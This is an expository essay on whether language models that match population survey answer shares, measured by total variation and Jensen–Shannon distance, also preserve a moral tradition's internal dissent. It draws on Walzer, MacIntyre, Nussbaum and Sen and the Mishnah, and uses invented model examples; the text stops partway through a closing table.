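# Whether matching population opinion distributions measures preservation of a tradition's internal dissent

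## Survey answer shares as a target for language models

Language models learn from large amounts of human writing to produce text. People ask them moral and political questions on which populations disagree. Since 2023, researchers have tested how well models reflect that disagreement by giving them opinion survey questions and comparing the results with the shares of people who chose each answer. A model scores better when its proportions are closer to the population's. This practice, survey matching, is a common test of pluralism, the capacity to represent many people's values and perspectives. Whether a good score also shows that a model has kept the minority arguments and critical voices of a moral tradition depends on what goes into the score.

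### One question and its percentages

In March 2025 the polling organisation Pew Research Center asked 3,605 US adults about the morality of gambling. *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) reports that 29% called it morally wrong, 20% morally acceptable, and 50% said it was not a moral issue. The remaining 1% gave no answer.

These percentages are a survey marginal, the shares of a population that chose each answer to a single question. In the same survey, 47% called abortion morally wrong, but the two marginals are not enough to determine how many people called both wrong. Pollsters also compute marginals for parts of a population. Among Catholics, 13% called using contraceptives morally wrong, 41% morally acceptable and 45% not a moral issue.

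Each percentage comes from a weighted count of responses. Some groups answer surveys less often than others, so pollsters weight each respondent to make the sample match the population.

### Getting comparable shares from a model

Comparing a model with a survey marginal requires a share for every answer option, but each reply gives only one answer. Researchers get these shares in several ways.

Before writing each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave models questions with lettered options and recorded the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and so on as the next token. They excluded the option to refuse and all tokens that weren't answer letters, then rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

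Repeated sampling works more like a poll. The researcher asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and counts the answers. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had models reply in free text, as if in an interview, without seeing the options. A second model then sorted each reply into an answer category. A researcher can also skip the sampling and ask a model directly what percentage of a group would choose each option.

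Persona prompting means telling a model to answer as a member of a described group or as a described person. It specifies whose answers the model should imitate and can be combined with any of the methods above. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, used instructions such as "Please simulate an answer from a group of Democrats." Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a more elaborate version in which each human respondent gets a "digital twin", a simulated respondent with that person's characteristics, and the twins' answers then receive ordinary survey weights.

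### Two measures of distance

Total variation distance is the simplest way to compare two sets of shares. Write P(y) for the share of people who chose answer y and Q(y) for the model's share. Then

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

where the sum runs over all the answers. The result is 0 for identical shares and 1 for shares with no answer in common. The table applies it to the gambling question, leaving out the people who gave no answer. Both models are invented.

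| Answer | US adults | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally wrong | 0.293 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Morally acceptable | 0.202 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Not a moral issue | 0.505 | 0.600 | 1 |

Model A's shares differ from the public's by 0.093, 0.002 and 0.095. These differences add up to 0.190, and half of that, 0.095, is the total variation distance. So 9.5% of model A's answers would have to change for its shares to match the public's. Model B always gives the most common answer. Its differences are 0.293, 0.202 and 0.495, so its total variation distance is 0.495.

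Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each set of shares with the average of the two, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Here KL(P‖M), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is Σ P(y) log [P(y) / M(y)]. It grows as P departs from M. Averaging P and M first keeps the Jensen–Shannon divergence finite even when a model never gives some answer. Many studies report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance. With logarithms to base 2, model A has a divergence of 0.009 and a distance of 0.097, while model B has a divergence of 0.307 and a distance of 0.554. The divergence and distance are easy to confuse, so Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask researchers to state which one they used and the base of the logarithm. They also recommend separate measures for rare answers.

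Neither formula accounts for the order of the options. If every respondent answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" gets the same total variation distance as one that always answers "not at all", as Santurkar and colleagues point out. For ordered scales they use the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how many steps along the scale the misplaced answers have to move. The gambling options have no such order, so total variation suits them.

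Scores depend heavily on how the researcher obtains the model's shares. Meister and colleagues averaged total variation distance, where lower is better, over three datasets. GPT-4 scored 0.550 by token probabilities, 0.278 when it wrote out 30 sample answers in a run, and 0.229 when it stated percentages. Giving every option an equal share would have scored 0.363, which is much better than GPT-4 did by token probabilities but worse than it did by the other two methods.

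Token probabilities tend to concentrate on one or two options, and a model's stated percentages can differ from its own behaviour. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked three open-weight models to predict the opinions of particular groups. On 37% of questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, the answer with the highest stated percentage was not the one with the highest token probability. A good score for stated percentages therefore shows what a model can report about a group, but not how the model answers when asked the question itself.

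Training also affects how closely models match survey answer shares. Grief-Albert and colleagues used 59 Pew questions on economic opinion to compare base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions of the same models trained further as assistants. In repeated sampling, the average total variation was between 0.248 and 0.274 for the base models and between 0.372 and 0.458 for the assistants. Claude Opus 4.6, which they asked only for percentages, scored 0.142.

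### Three kinds of pluralism

A small distance is a success only if the developer aimed to match the population. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for building pluralistic AI systems, defines three aims a developer might have.

A model is Overton pluralistic if it sets out the whole range of reasonable answers in a single response. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. They have advice-giving in mind, where a model might otherwise push one opinion. Deciding which answers are reasonable is difficult, and a poor choice produces false balance.

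A model has steerable pluralism if it faithfully takes up a given perspective when told to. The perspective can be a culture, a school of philosophy or a single value. Users who want a model to work from their own outlook need this property. If the description is too broad, the model may produce a stereotype.

A model is distributionally pluralistic if, over many samples, it gives each answer in the same proportion as a target population does. This matters most when the model stands in for a population, for example to test a questionnaire before a real survey. Someone has to choose the population, and there is no obvious choice for a general-purpose chatbot. A model that meets this standard will also give harmful answers often if they are common in the population.

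Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the difference with an invented question about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Half the residents want a broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions and 20% want to keep current access. An Overton-pluralistic response describes all three positions. A steerable model told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility answers consistently with that priority. A distributionally pluralistic model gives the three answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time over many runs, and each run can give one answer without mentioning the others.

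Survey matching tests distributional pluralism. With persona prompts, it also tests part of steerable pluralism, namely whether the model's answers move towards the real answers of the group in the prompt. It does not test Overton pluralism, because it does not measure whether a single response contains several views.

### How survey matching became a standard test

OpinionQA is one of two datasets from 2023 that gave the method its usual form. Santurkar and colleagues built it from 15 of Pew's American polls. It has 1,498 questions, with answer shares for the US public and for 60 demographic groups. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and the answers of all 60 groups were closer to the general public's than any model's were. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put a probability above 0.99 on one option. The researchers offered the dataset as a way to find misrepresented groups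 and warned against treating it as a benchmark to optimise indiscriminately. They noted that a perfect match could also reproduce human biases.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the approach across countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. They measured the similarity between a model's answers and a country's as one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, averaged over questions. They tested one model, made by their employer, Anthropic. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, the model assigned "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians surveyed chose that answer.

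Both datasets were still in use in late 2026. Liu and colleagues used questions from each to test six models. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, used 2,088 GlobalOpinionQA questions and 131 countries to compare ways of estimating national opinion where no survey exists. Their method constructs demographic groups for a country, generates several perspectives within each group and averages the answer shares. With Qwen3-14B, it reached a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.276, compared with 0.337 for an earlier method that combines models trained on the writing of different communities.

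Wu and Bodhwani reviewed the field up to October 2026 and sorted 29 papers by the kind of pluralism and the population each addressed. Some papers counted more than once, making 38 entries. Of these, 18 concerned distributional pluralism, 16 steerable pluralism and 4 Overton pluralism, including the benchmark OvertonBench. The counts cover only papers that met the review's criteria, so they are a rough guide to where researchers have worked.

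Pollsters now use the same comparison to judge whether AI respondents can replace human ones. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), digital twins running on Claude Opus 4.6 answered three surveys from the first half of 2026. Their results differed from the human results by an average of 12 percentage points. The error was about 16 points for Republicans and Republican leaners, and 15 points for Black adults.

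### Construct validity and the case for survey matching

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to measure. A construct is a quantity that nobody can measure directly, such as reasoning ability or pluralism. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl and gives its two original requirements: scores should agree with other measures of the same construct and diverge from measures of different constructs.

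A measure can be valid for one claim and not for another. A spelling test is good evidence about spelling but weak evidence about whether someone can write a persuasive essay. Developers of AI benchmarks often don't show that their scores support the claims they make from them. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the articles describing them presented evidence of construct validity.

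Survey matching provides strong evidence that a model is distributionally pluralistic on the surveyed questions, because the score compares the quantities used in the definition. The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from how researchers obtain the model's answer shares and from sampling error in the survey. Broader claims need further evidence. Durmus and colleagues call the construct validity of their measures limited, since nobody designed the surveys for language models. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether a match on multiple-choice questions carries over to open conversation.

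One advantage of survey matching is its low cost. The surveys already exist, and once a model has chosen among fixed options, scoring takes only arithmetic, so there is no need to pay experts to grade essays. Large simulations are still expensive. Pew Research Center cut one sample from 8,512 people to 6,700 because of the price of running Claude Opus 4.6.

The target also comes from real people's answers, so it can be used to check plausible stereotypes. Durmus and colleagues asked their model how someone from Russia would answer a question about sex between unmarried adults. The model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9%, but about 31% of Russians chose that answer in the survey. It justified its answer with Orthodox Christian morality and traditional family values, which a reader might have found convincing.

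Surveys also count each person equally. A respondent gives one answer per question, and weights correct for groups that the sample over- or under-represents. In published writing, a few prolific authors can produce much of the text. The 29% of Americans who consider gambling wrong count as 29% in a survey whether or not any of them has written about it.

Finally, the comparison exposes models that give only the majority answer. In January 2026, 69% of US adults told Pew that they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country. According to Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026), 70% of the respondents simulated with Claude Opus 4.6 were dissatisfied, as were 100% of those simulated with GPT-5.1. Both models would pass a test of the most common answer, even though GPT-5.1's simulated respondents included no one representing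 the 31% of adults who did not say they were dissatisfied.

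## Internal dissent in a moral tradition

Survey shares measure how many people hold a view, but a moral tradition also contains arguments, including some against what most of its members believe. An internal dissenter disagrees with the tradition's prevailing view and argues from texts, values or practices that the tradition accepts. For example, a Christian who quotes the Gospels against a church's wealth is an internal dissenter, but an atheist who objects to the same wealth because there is no God to serve is not.

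### Criticism from shared principles

In *Interpretation and Social Criticism*, an influential account of this kind of criticism, the American political philosopher Michael Walzer (1985) describes three ways of doing moral philosophy. On the path of discovery, a prophet brings back God's law, or a philosopher steps away from ordinary life to find objective moral truths. On the path of invention, philosophers design a new morality by a procedure that should lead everyone to agree. The path of interpretation starts from the morality people already share. Walzer compares it to a judge's work of finding meaning in a mass of conflicting laws and precedents, and he thinks interpretation best describes how people argue. Someone who begins by asking what is right soon moves to narrower questions, such as what equal opportunity requires, and these make sense only within a particular way of life.

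Walzer argues that people can criticise a morality by interpreting it, because a shared morality includes the principles people use to justify their behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. Those principles appear in laws, sacred texts, stories and rituals. People seldom live up to them, and a critic can point out where they fall short.

Rulers also give critics material to use against them. Following Marx and the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, Walzer argues that a ruling group has to present its interests as everyone's, which means making some concessions to the people it rules. For the French revolutionaries, equality mainly meant equality before the law and careers open to talent. But the word also had broader meanings that appealed to poorer citizens, and later radicals used them to attack capitalism.

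Walzer's connected critic argues as a member of a society and from its own values. Walzer gives Gandhi and George Orwell as examples, and contrasts them with an imperial judge in a colony, who applies principles from elsewhere and has no other interest in the place. Connected critics need to keep some distance from people in power, but they don't have to detach from the whole society. John Locke wrote his defence of religious toleration in exile in Holland, but he relied on a belief that English Protestants already held, that only sincere faith can save a person. It follows from this belief that forcing someone to worship can't save them.

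Walzer also denies that counting opinions can show what a shared morality requires. Everyone who shares a morality interprets it, but the best interpretation is not the sum of the others, which would be "the product of a complicated piece of survey research". Similarly, the best reading of a poem may be a new one that explains the poem better than earlier readings did. Ordinary members still matter, because an interpretation succeeds only if they can recognise themselves in it. If they reject it, the argument can continue, since people change their minds and new members join.

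### Amos and Jonah

Walzer's main example is Amos, a prophet in Israel in the eighth century BCE. A new upper class had grown rich while others became poorer. Amos accused the rich of lying down beside altars on clothes they had taken as security for loans. The accusation depends on a law in Exodus that requires a lender who takes a neighbour's cloak to return it by sunset, because the borrower has nothing else to sleep in. Amos didn't explain the law, so Walzer infers that his listeners knew it.

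Amos also attacked merchants who observed the Sabbath but were impatient for it to end so they could go back to cheating the poor with false weights. He told them that God rejected their worship while they behaved like this. As Walzer reconstructs the argument, laws against oppression take precedence over Sabbath laws, and listeners could remember that one purpose of the Sabbath was to let servants rest. They could also remember that God had freed their ancestors from slavery in Egypt, so rich Israelites who exploited the poor were repeating the Egyptians' crime.

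Israel's religious traditions were varied and contentious, and Amos went beyond reminding people of old rules by making central what priests treated as secondary. The priest Amaziah opposed him, and Amos apparently had to leave the shrine where he was preaching. Walzer notes that Amaziah offered no rival account of the religion and takes this as a kind of admission that Amos had a convincing case. This is weak evidence because the story of their confrontation comes from the book of Amos.

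In the book of Jonah, by contrast, an Israelite prophet goes to the foreign city of Nineveh and announces that it will fall in forty days. He mentions no local law, text or memory. The people repent anyway, so criticism from outside can work. But Walzer thinks such a critic can appeal only to a minimal code against violence and cruelty, which almost every society accepts. Amos could describe particular abuses and explain why they were wrong for the people he addressed.

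### Traditions as continuing arguments

According to *MacIntyre Narrative Rationality and Faith*, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre defines a tradition as an argument, extended through time, about authoritative texts and voices. Its members redefine their basic agreements through conflicts with outsiders who reject those agreements and through debates among themselves about interpretation.

Alasdair MacIntyre writes that "traditions, when vital, embody continuities of conflict" in a passage from *After Virtue* reproduced in Waggish's *Alasdair MacIntyre on Tradition*. His example is a university, whose common life consists partly of a continuous argument about what a university is and ought to be. He rejects the view, which he associates with the conservative thinker Edmund Burke, that tradition means stability without conflict, and says that a tradition like that is dying or dead.

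In *Alasdair MacIntyre's Tradition-Constituted Enquiry in Polanyian Perspective*, Flett sets out the stages MacIntyre sees in a tradition's development. At first, a community accepts its texts and authorities without question. Later, its members question them systematically and produce rival interpretations. They then revise their beliefs to overcome the faults they found and judge their progress against the problems that remain. Sometimes they stop making progress by their own standards, which MacIntyre calls an epistemological crisis. To resolve it, they need new ideas that solve the problems, explain why the old ideas failed and stay continuous with the tradition's defining beliefs.

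On this view, even dissenters who lost are part of a tradition's reasoning, because their objections show which faults people found and which solutions they tried. A summary of what members now believe leaves out that history.

In *Internal Criticism and Indian Rationalist Traditions*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen (1987) challenge the common view that Indian culture is essentially mystical. They criticize a standard anthology for playing down dissent within Indian philosophy. Its editors called a concentration on the spiritual the chief mark of that philosophy and, though they included long extracts from the atheist and materialist Cārvāka school, treated such departures as relatively minor. Nussbaum and Sen reply that a fourteenth-century survey of Indian philosophies gave this school its whole first chapter and described it sympathetically. They also point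 to Indian work on logic, mathematics and statecraft, and to the Buddha's reasons for agnosticism. They accept that India has plenty of mysticism, but object to the exclusion of almost everything else.

Nussbaum and Sen wrote for a United Nations research institute on economic development, where researchers worried that new technology would undermine traditional values. To protect a tradition's values, people first have to decide which ones are central. One rule is to preserve the values that most people share. Nussbaum and Sen call this a "particularly mindless and insensitive" way of ranking values and consider it especially unsuitable for a society as varied as India.

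They propose criticism that uses the culture's own resources and comes from people immersed in its life, but that can still reject traditional beliefs. Their model is Aristotle, who used what people believed to correct what they said. Greeks often said that honour was the main goal in life. Aristotle pointed out that they did not prize honour won by bad deeds or given by mistake, so they must have valued excellent action more deeply.

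### Why the Mishnah records losing opinions

The Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from around 200 CE, records many disputes between rabbis. When one rabbi disagrees with the rest, the law follows the majority. Jewish Virtual Library's *Majority Rule* traces this rule to a phrase in Exodus 23:2. In a part of the Mishnah called Eduyot, the rabbis ask why anyone should record the lone opinion.

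According to Eduyot 1:5, lone opinions are recorded so that a later court may prefer one and rely on it. Ordinarily, a court can overturn another court's decision only if it exceeds that court in both wisdom and number. Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Eduyot.1.5* interprets the passage to mean that a recorded minority opinion gives later courts another way to change the law. The commentator adds that the reason given in the passage is cryptic and that others explain it differently.

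Rabbi Judah gives the opposite reason for recording minority opinions in Eduyot 1:6. If someone claims to have received a ruling as tradition, others can consult the record and reply that it was only one person's rejected opinion. Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Eduyot.1.6* notes the irony that Rabbi Judah's explanation is itself a recorded minority opinion.

The disagreement may be narrower than it looks. A traditional commentary in *Mishnayos Eduyos Perek 1 Mishnah 6* limits Rabbi Judah's question to opinions that no court ever followed. Mishnah Yomit discusses another reading, in which he was asking about opinions their holders had withdrawn. On either reading, he could be right about those opinions while the first answer holds for others.

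People need only the ruling and a note that the majority rejected it to recognise a rejected opinion. A court considering whether to revive the opinion also needs some reason to prefer it, so a record of the original reasons helps.

### Five parts of dissent

A record can keep some parts of a dissent and lose others. The table separates five parts, using Amos's criticism of the pious rich.

| Part | In Amos's case | What it tells the audience |
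|---|---|---|
| The minority position | Worship without justice is worthless | That someone disagrees |
| Its reasons | The rich cheat the poor and keep their cloaks | Why someone might agree |
| Its appeal to shared premises | The law of the pledge, the purpose of the Sabbath, the escape from Egypt | Why they are already committed to agreeing |
| Its replies to the majority | The Israelites brought no sacrifices during their forty years in the wilderness | What the critic says to people who think that God mainly wants sacrifices |
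| The identity of the critics | An Israelite prophet who takes the side of the poor | Who objects, and on whose behalf |

Reasons and shared premises are easy to confuse. A modern utilitarian, who judges actions by their effects on happiness, could also condemn the merchants because false weights cause suffering. That is a good reason, but if a historian attributed it to Amos, readers would no longer see why the merchants were breaking their own commitments.

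Replies to the majority are also easy to lose, because a summary can stop after each side's opening case. Amos's reply conflicts with the Exodus story as it now stands, in which the Israelites did offer sacrifices in the wilderness. Walzer suggests that Amos may have known a different version. Readers can weigh Amos's reply, or notice this conflict, only if someone has recorded the reply.

Who makes an argument affects how people receive it. John Stuart Mill wanted people to hear opposing arguments from those who believe them, and Walzer adds that listeners discount criticism from enemies. The philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre opposed France's war in Algeria on principles well known in France, such as self-determination. But he accepted the label of traitor, and Walzer thinks this undermined his standing as a critic of French society.

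Accounts of dissent sometimes identify the critic but omit the critic's reasons. Walzer retells a story from the Talmud, a later collection of rabbinic debate, in which Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with all his colleagues on a point of law. After his arguments fail, he calls for miracles. A carob tree flies through the air, a stream runs backwards, and finally a voice from heaven declares him right. Rabbi Joshua answers with a line from Deuteronomy about the law: "It is not in heaven," so the sages have to decide by argument. Walzer's version names the dissenter and describes every miracle but leaves out the point of law and all of Eliezer's arguments.

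### Hard cases

Rabbi Eliezer was alone in his view, but internal dissent has no minimum size, so his disagreement counts as long as he argued from the law he shared with his colleagues. The miracles he invoked do not help it qualify, because his colleagues did not accept them as evidence on a legal question. For the same reason, a prophet who relied only on a private revelation would not count as an internal dissenter.

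Criticism based on a new theory may not count as internal dissent. Walzer observes that Freud could have criticised sexual morality by appealing to liberal ideas of freedom, as later critics did. Freud instead argued from his own psychological discoveries, which most people around him did not accept.

A school with no living adherents can still supply internal dissent. No organised Cārvāka school exists today, but people can read its arguments and take them up again, just as a later Jewish court can revive a lone opinion. However, no adherents are left to answer new objections or to complain that a summary is unfair.

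Another reason the Cārvāka school is a hard case is that whether its members count as insiders depends on which tradition one has in mind. The school rejected the Vedas, the scriptures whose authority orthodox Hindu schools accept. Its members therefore look like outside critics of those schools, but like insiders in Indian philosophy as a whole, where rival schools debated one another.

An outsider's objection counts as internal dissent only if it relies on premises from inside the tradition. Walzer describes a missionary who judges local life by a wholly foreign standard. The missionary is asking local people to convert, and they may not even understand the complaint. Once they have absorbed the new ideas into their culture, however, local critics can use those ideas.

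Nussbaum and Sen count more criticism as internal, because they regard a society's knowledge of other societies as part of its own culture. Critics in Iran can cite the freedom of women elsewhere and still be internal critics, if they are responding to what they have learned. Nussbaum and Sen also allow foreigners to take part if they understand the culture well enough, for example through its history and literature. A foreigner who argues from a tradition's own texts can therefore supply every part of dissent in the table except a member's identity.

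The last case is a minority that disagrees without giving a reason. Someone who ticks an unpopular answer on a survey may have excellent reasons, but the tick contains no argument, so it does not meet the definition of internal dissent. Other people show disagreement through what they do. The blogger behind Waggish thinks that the continuous argument MacIntyre describes takes place mainly through conflicting practices, with little explicit debate about definitions. Walzer believes that many ordinary Israelites were already praying without priests when the prophets began to play down sacrifice. Such habits are evidence of disagreement, and they become internal dissent when someone argues from them.

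A dissenter's reason can also be easy to miss. Akavia ben Mehalalel, another rabbi in the Mishnah, held four opinions against the majority. In *Mishnayos Eduyos Perek 5 Mishnah 7*, he tells his son from his deathbed to give them up. Akavia explains that he had learned them from many people and his opponents had learned the contrary from many people, so each side kept to what it had heard. He says his son had heard them from only one person and should follow the many. Akavia does not argue for the opinions themselves here, but he appeals to faithful transmission, which his opponents also accepted, so his dissent meets the definition. His reason is unusual because it justified him, but not his son, in holding the opinions.

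### The charge of conservatism

Walzer takes seriously the objection that a critic who starts from existing beliefs will end up defending them. He replies that moral standards are usually more demanding than people's behaviour, so defenders of existing arrangements have to strain to make the two fit. He also thinks moral progress owes less to new principles than to including people whom the old principles had left out.

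In *Social Criticism and Social Theory*, Walzer tries to answer a stronger version of the objection from the German philosopher Axel Honneth. Honneth argues that the prophet Isaiah condemned particular wrongs by the rich but stayed within the limits of acceptable religious discourse. To criticise a whole form of society, he says, a critic needs a theory of how it arose as an unintended result of events or of people's actions. Marx had such a theory. Walzer replies that exploitation is wrong whether or not Marx's economics is right. He adds that Marx was often mistaken and inspired bad politics, and that the English socialist R. H. Tawney, who owed much to the biblical prophets, criticised capitalism more accurately. On the limits of acceptable discourse, Walzer cannot think of one American national myth that critics left alone in the debates after the September 2001 attacks.

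MacIntyre's account allows for even greater change. Flett explains that members of a tradition can learn a rival one from the inside, as if it were a second first language. If they then find that it solves problems theirs cannot, their own standards give them a reason to admit defeat.

These replies show that internal critics can reach radical conclusions, but not that they can challenge every injustice. Walzer concedes that small, embattled communities may give critics little to work with, so a critic among the Amish or Hasidic Jews might have to appeal to Protestantism or Judaism more generally, or to American liberalism. Nussbaum and Sen say that a belief in women's inferiority often conflicts with a society's other values, or weakens when people look closely at women's lives, but they admit that this doesn't always happen. A complete record of a tradition's internal dissent could therefore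 omit serious objections to the tradition.

### Who counts as inside

Someone has to decide where a tradition's boundaries lie. Nussbaum and Sen ask whether India has a single culture, and whether the United States does. Two religious groups in one country may disagree about which values are deepest, and a procedure that favours one group's values will seem unfair to the other.

Powerful people can also use the boundary against their critics. Walzer quotes André Brink, an Afrikaner writer who opposed apartheid. Brink wrote that the establishment treated Afrikaner dissidents as traitors because apartheid had taken over the definition of what Afrikaners stood for. He thought the dissidents were defending the best of their heritage.

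Nussbaum and Sen reply that cultures overlap and belong to larger groups, so a critic whom one community rejects may still be an insider in a wider one. They concede that their method does not address toleration or the right to choose different ways of life, which need to be added as ground rules. Walzer gives the final say to everyone who takes part in a moral culture, including people with no special learning, and expects them to go on disagreeing.

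It helps to look at a critic's premises before asking whether the critic belongs to the tradition. Anyone can check whether Brink appealed to values that his opponents also claimed, without asking them whether he was a true Afrikaner. But someone still has to choose which texts and values count. Researchers face the same choice when they use a tradition's written record to compile a reference set, the list of arguments they check a model's output against.

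Measuring dissent also requires choosing what counts as the prevailing view. The Catholic Church teaches that contraception is wrong, but only 13% of the Catholics in Pew's March 2025 survey agreed. The dissenters are the Catholics who accept contraception if the prevailing view is Church teaching, but they are the 13% if it is the majority opinion in the survey.

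## The inference from matched answer shares to retained dissent

Survey shares are much easier to obtain than a list of a tradition's arguments, so it is tempting to let a good match on the shares stand for the arguments too. Written out, the inference has three premises:

1. The model's answers match the survey.
2. The survey records the tradition's disagreement.
3. A model that keeps the disagreement also keeps the dissent.

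If all three are true, the model has kept the dissent. Researchers seldom write out this argument, but the names they give their scores can suggest it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares language models with Asian public opinion and uses "representativeness" for a score that rises as a model's answer shares get closer to the survey's. A reader could easily take a high score to mean that the model represents what people think and why.

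Whether the second premise is true depends on what closed questions can record, so we will assume for now that it is. The other two premises have separate problems.

### What has to match

A model's answers can be the percentages it states or the individual replies it gives. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. When asked to describe the distribution in a single call, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. They found a similar gap on 100 OpinionQA questions, where GPT-4o's total variation distance from the survey was 0.46 when it answered as 100 different personas and 0.22 when it stated the percentages.

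*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting closed answers, using ten open-weight models and four political surveys. Even among these methods, it found significant differences in how well the results matched people's answers. The first premise can therefore hold for a model's estimates but not for its replies. Someone who asks a chatbot a moral question usually gets a reply, so a match on estimates is weak evidence of which views users will come across.

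A match for a whole population can also hide errors about the groups within it. In an invented example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question. In one group 80% choose A, and in the other 20% do. A model swaps the two shares. Its overall share for A is still 50%, so the total variation distance is zero for the population, but it is 0.6 within each group. If the groups were a tradition's conservatives and reformers, the model would have given each side the other's opinions.

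Real errors may be less extreme. Wu and colleagues used respondents' individual records to check their Demographic Pluralism method on groups defined by age, gender, education, religion and ethnicity. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average Jensen–Shannon distance was 0.211 for countries and 0.267 for the groups, so the model was less accurate about the groups. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.80, meaning that closer national matches tended to come with closer group matches.

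Finally, a model can match a survey without simulating anyone. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, compared panels of up to 500 simulated respondents with a direct request for the population's percentages, averaged over up to 20 repetitions. Over nine pairings of a model with a set of survey questions, the panels were wrong by 12.39 percentage points on average and the direct request by 6.27. For three demographic groups whose results were unpublished, both approaches did slightly worse than using the national percentages for each group. So a model may match a published survey because it estimates the national figures well, which it could do without being able to reproduce any respondent's thinking. Doudkin discloses a commercial interest in simulated panels, but these results count against the usual way of validating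 them.

### A dispute about lending at interest

An invented case shows how answer shares and arguments can come apart. A survey asks the members of a religious tradition whether their law should forbid or permit lending at interest. Of those who answer, 70% say "forbid" and 30% say "permit". The permitters have three arguments, all from premises that the other members accept:

- Scripture bans interest to protect poor people who borrow in order to eat, so the ban does not cover a merchant who borrows to buy a ship.
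- The law makes people pay for losses they cause, and a borrower causes the lender to lose the profit that the money would have earned.
- The law lets owners charge rent for a house, and a loan can be just as useful to a borrower as a house is to a tenant.

Model B (not the model B in the gambling example) answers "forbid" in 70% of runs and "permit" in 30%. Every "permit" answer comes with the same reason, that adults should be free to make any contract they like. None of the permitters argues this, and it is not an accepted reason within the tradition.

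Model C outputs "forbid" on every forced-choice question, but its answers to open questions about lending present all three of the permitters' arguments.

| | Forced choices (forbid / permit) | Total variation distance | Argument coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 70% / 30% | – | – |
| Model B | 70% / 30% | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Model C | 100% / 0% | 0.30 | 3 of 3 |

Argument coverage here is the share of the permitters' three arguments that a model states recognisably. Model B matches the survey exactly but states none of them, so a match is not sufficient for keeping dissent. A printed copy of the survey results would match equally well. A match is not necessary either, because model C states all three arguments despite a mismatch of 0.30. A model that always answered "forbid" and could not explain why anyone would disagree would have the same mismatch as model C.

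Model B has kept one of the five parts of dissent, the minority position. It has replaced the reasons for that position with ones that appeal to nothing the majority believes. A member who heard them might conclude that permitters care more about free markets than about the law.

A fair objection is that nobody has built a model like B. Language models learn positions and reasons from the same writing, so a model that gives the right share of "permit" answers might usually have learned the permitters' reasons too. The lending case shows that a model can match the answer shares without having learned the arguments, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

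Some evidence suggests that matched answer shares are only loosely linked to retained dissent. Wu and colleagues changed the model that wrote the short opinions for each demographic group in their method, from Mistral-7B-Instruct to the larger Qwen3-32B, but kept the same model for answering the survey questions. Across 665,264 matched groups, the two models' opinions had an average similarity of about 0.50, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions that Mistral wrote for the same group had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.79 with each other. Yet the average Jensen–Shannon distance from the GlobalOpinionQA survey results rose only slightly, from 0.268 to 0.279. It rose more on a smaller set of health and environment questions, from 0.255 to 0.310.

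So quite different explanations can lead to nearly the same answer shares. However, the similarity score reflects wording and topic as well as argument, and the study did not compare either set of opinions with real respondents' reasons. Wu and Bodhwani conclude more generally that matching answer frequencies does not show that a model has recovered people's reasons, and that a claim to have done so needs separate evidence.

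GPT-4o, as tested by Jang and colleagues, is the closest real example of model C. It never gave the 30% answer in 200 tries, but it could describe the split accurately. Unlike model C, however, it retained a percentage rather than arguments.

### Which dissents go together

Dissent often extends over several questions, and matching each question separately leaves open who dissents on what. Suppose that half of a tradition's members reject its teaching on lending and half reject its teaching on divorce. If p and q are the shares who dissent on each question, the share who dissent on both has these limits:

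max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ share dissenting on both ≤ min(p, q)

If p and q are the shares of members who dissent on each of two questions, the share who dissent on both must fall within limits that statisticians call Fréchet bounds. It can't be larger than the smaller of p and q, and it must be above zero if p and q add up to more than 1, because the two groups then have to overlap. With p and q both at 0.5, anywhere from 0 to 50% of members may dissent on both questions.

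| | Both shares at 50%, overlap of 50% | Both shares at 50%, overlap of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reject both teachings | 50% | 0% |
| Reject lending teaching only | 0% | 50% |
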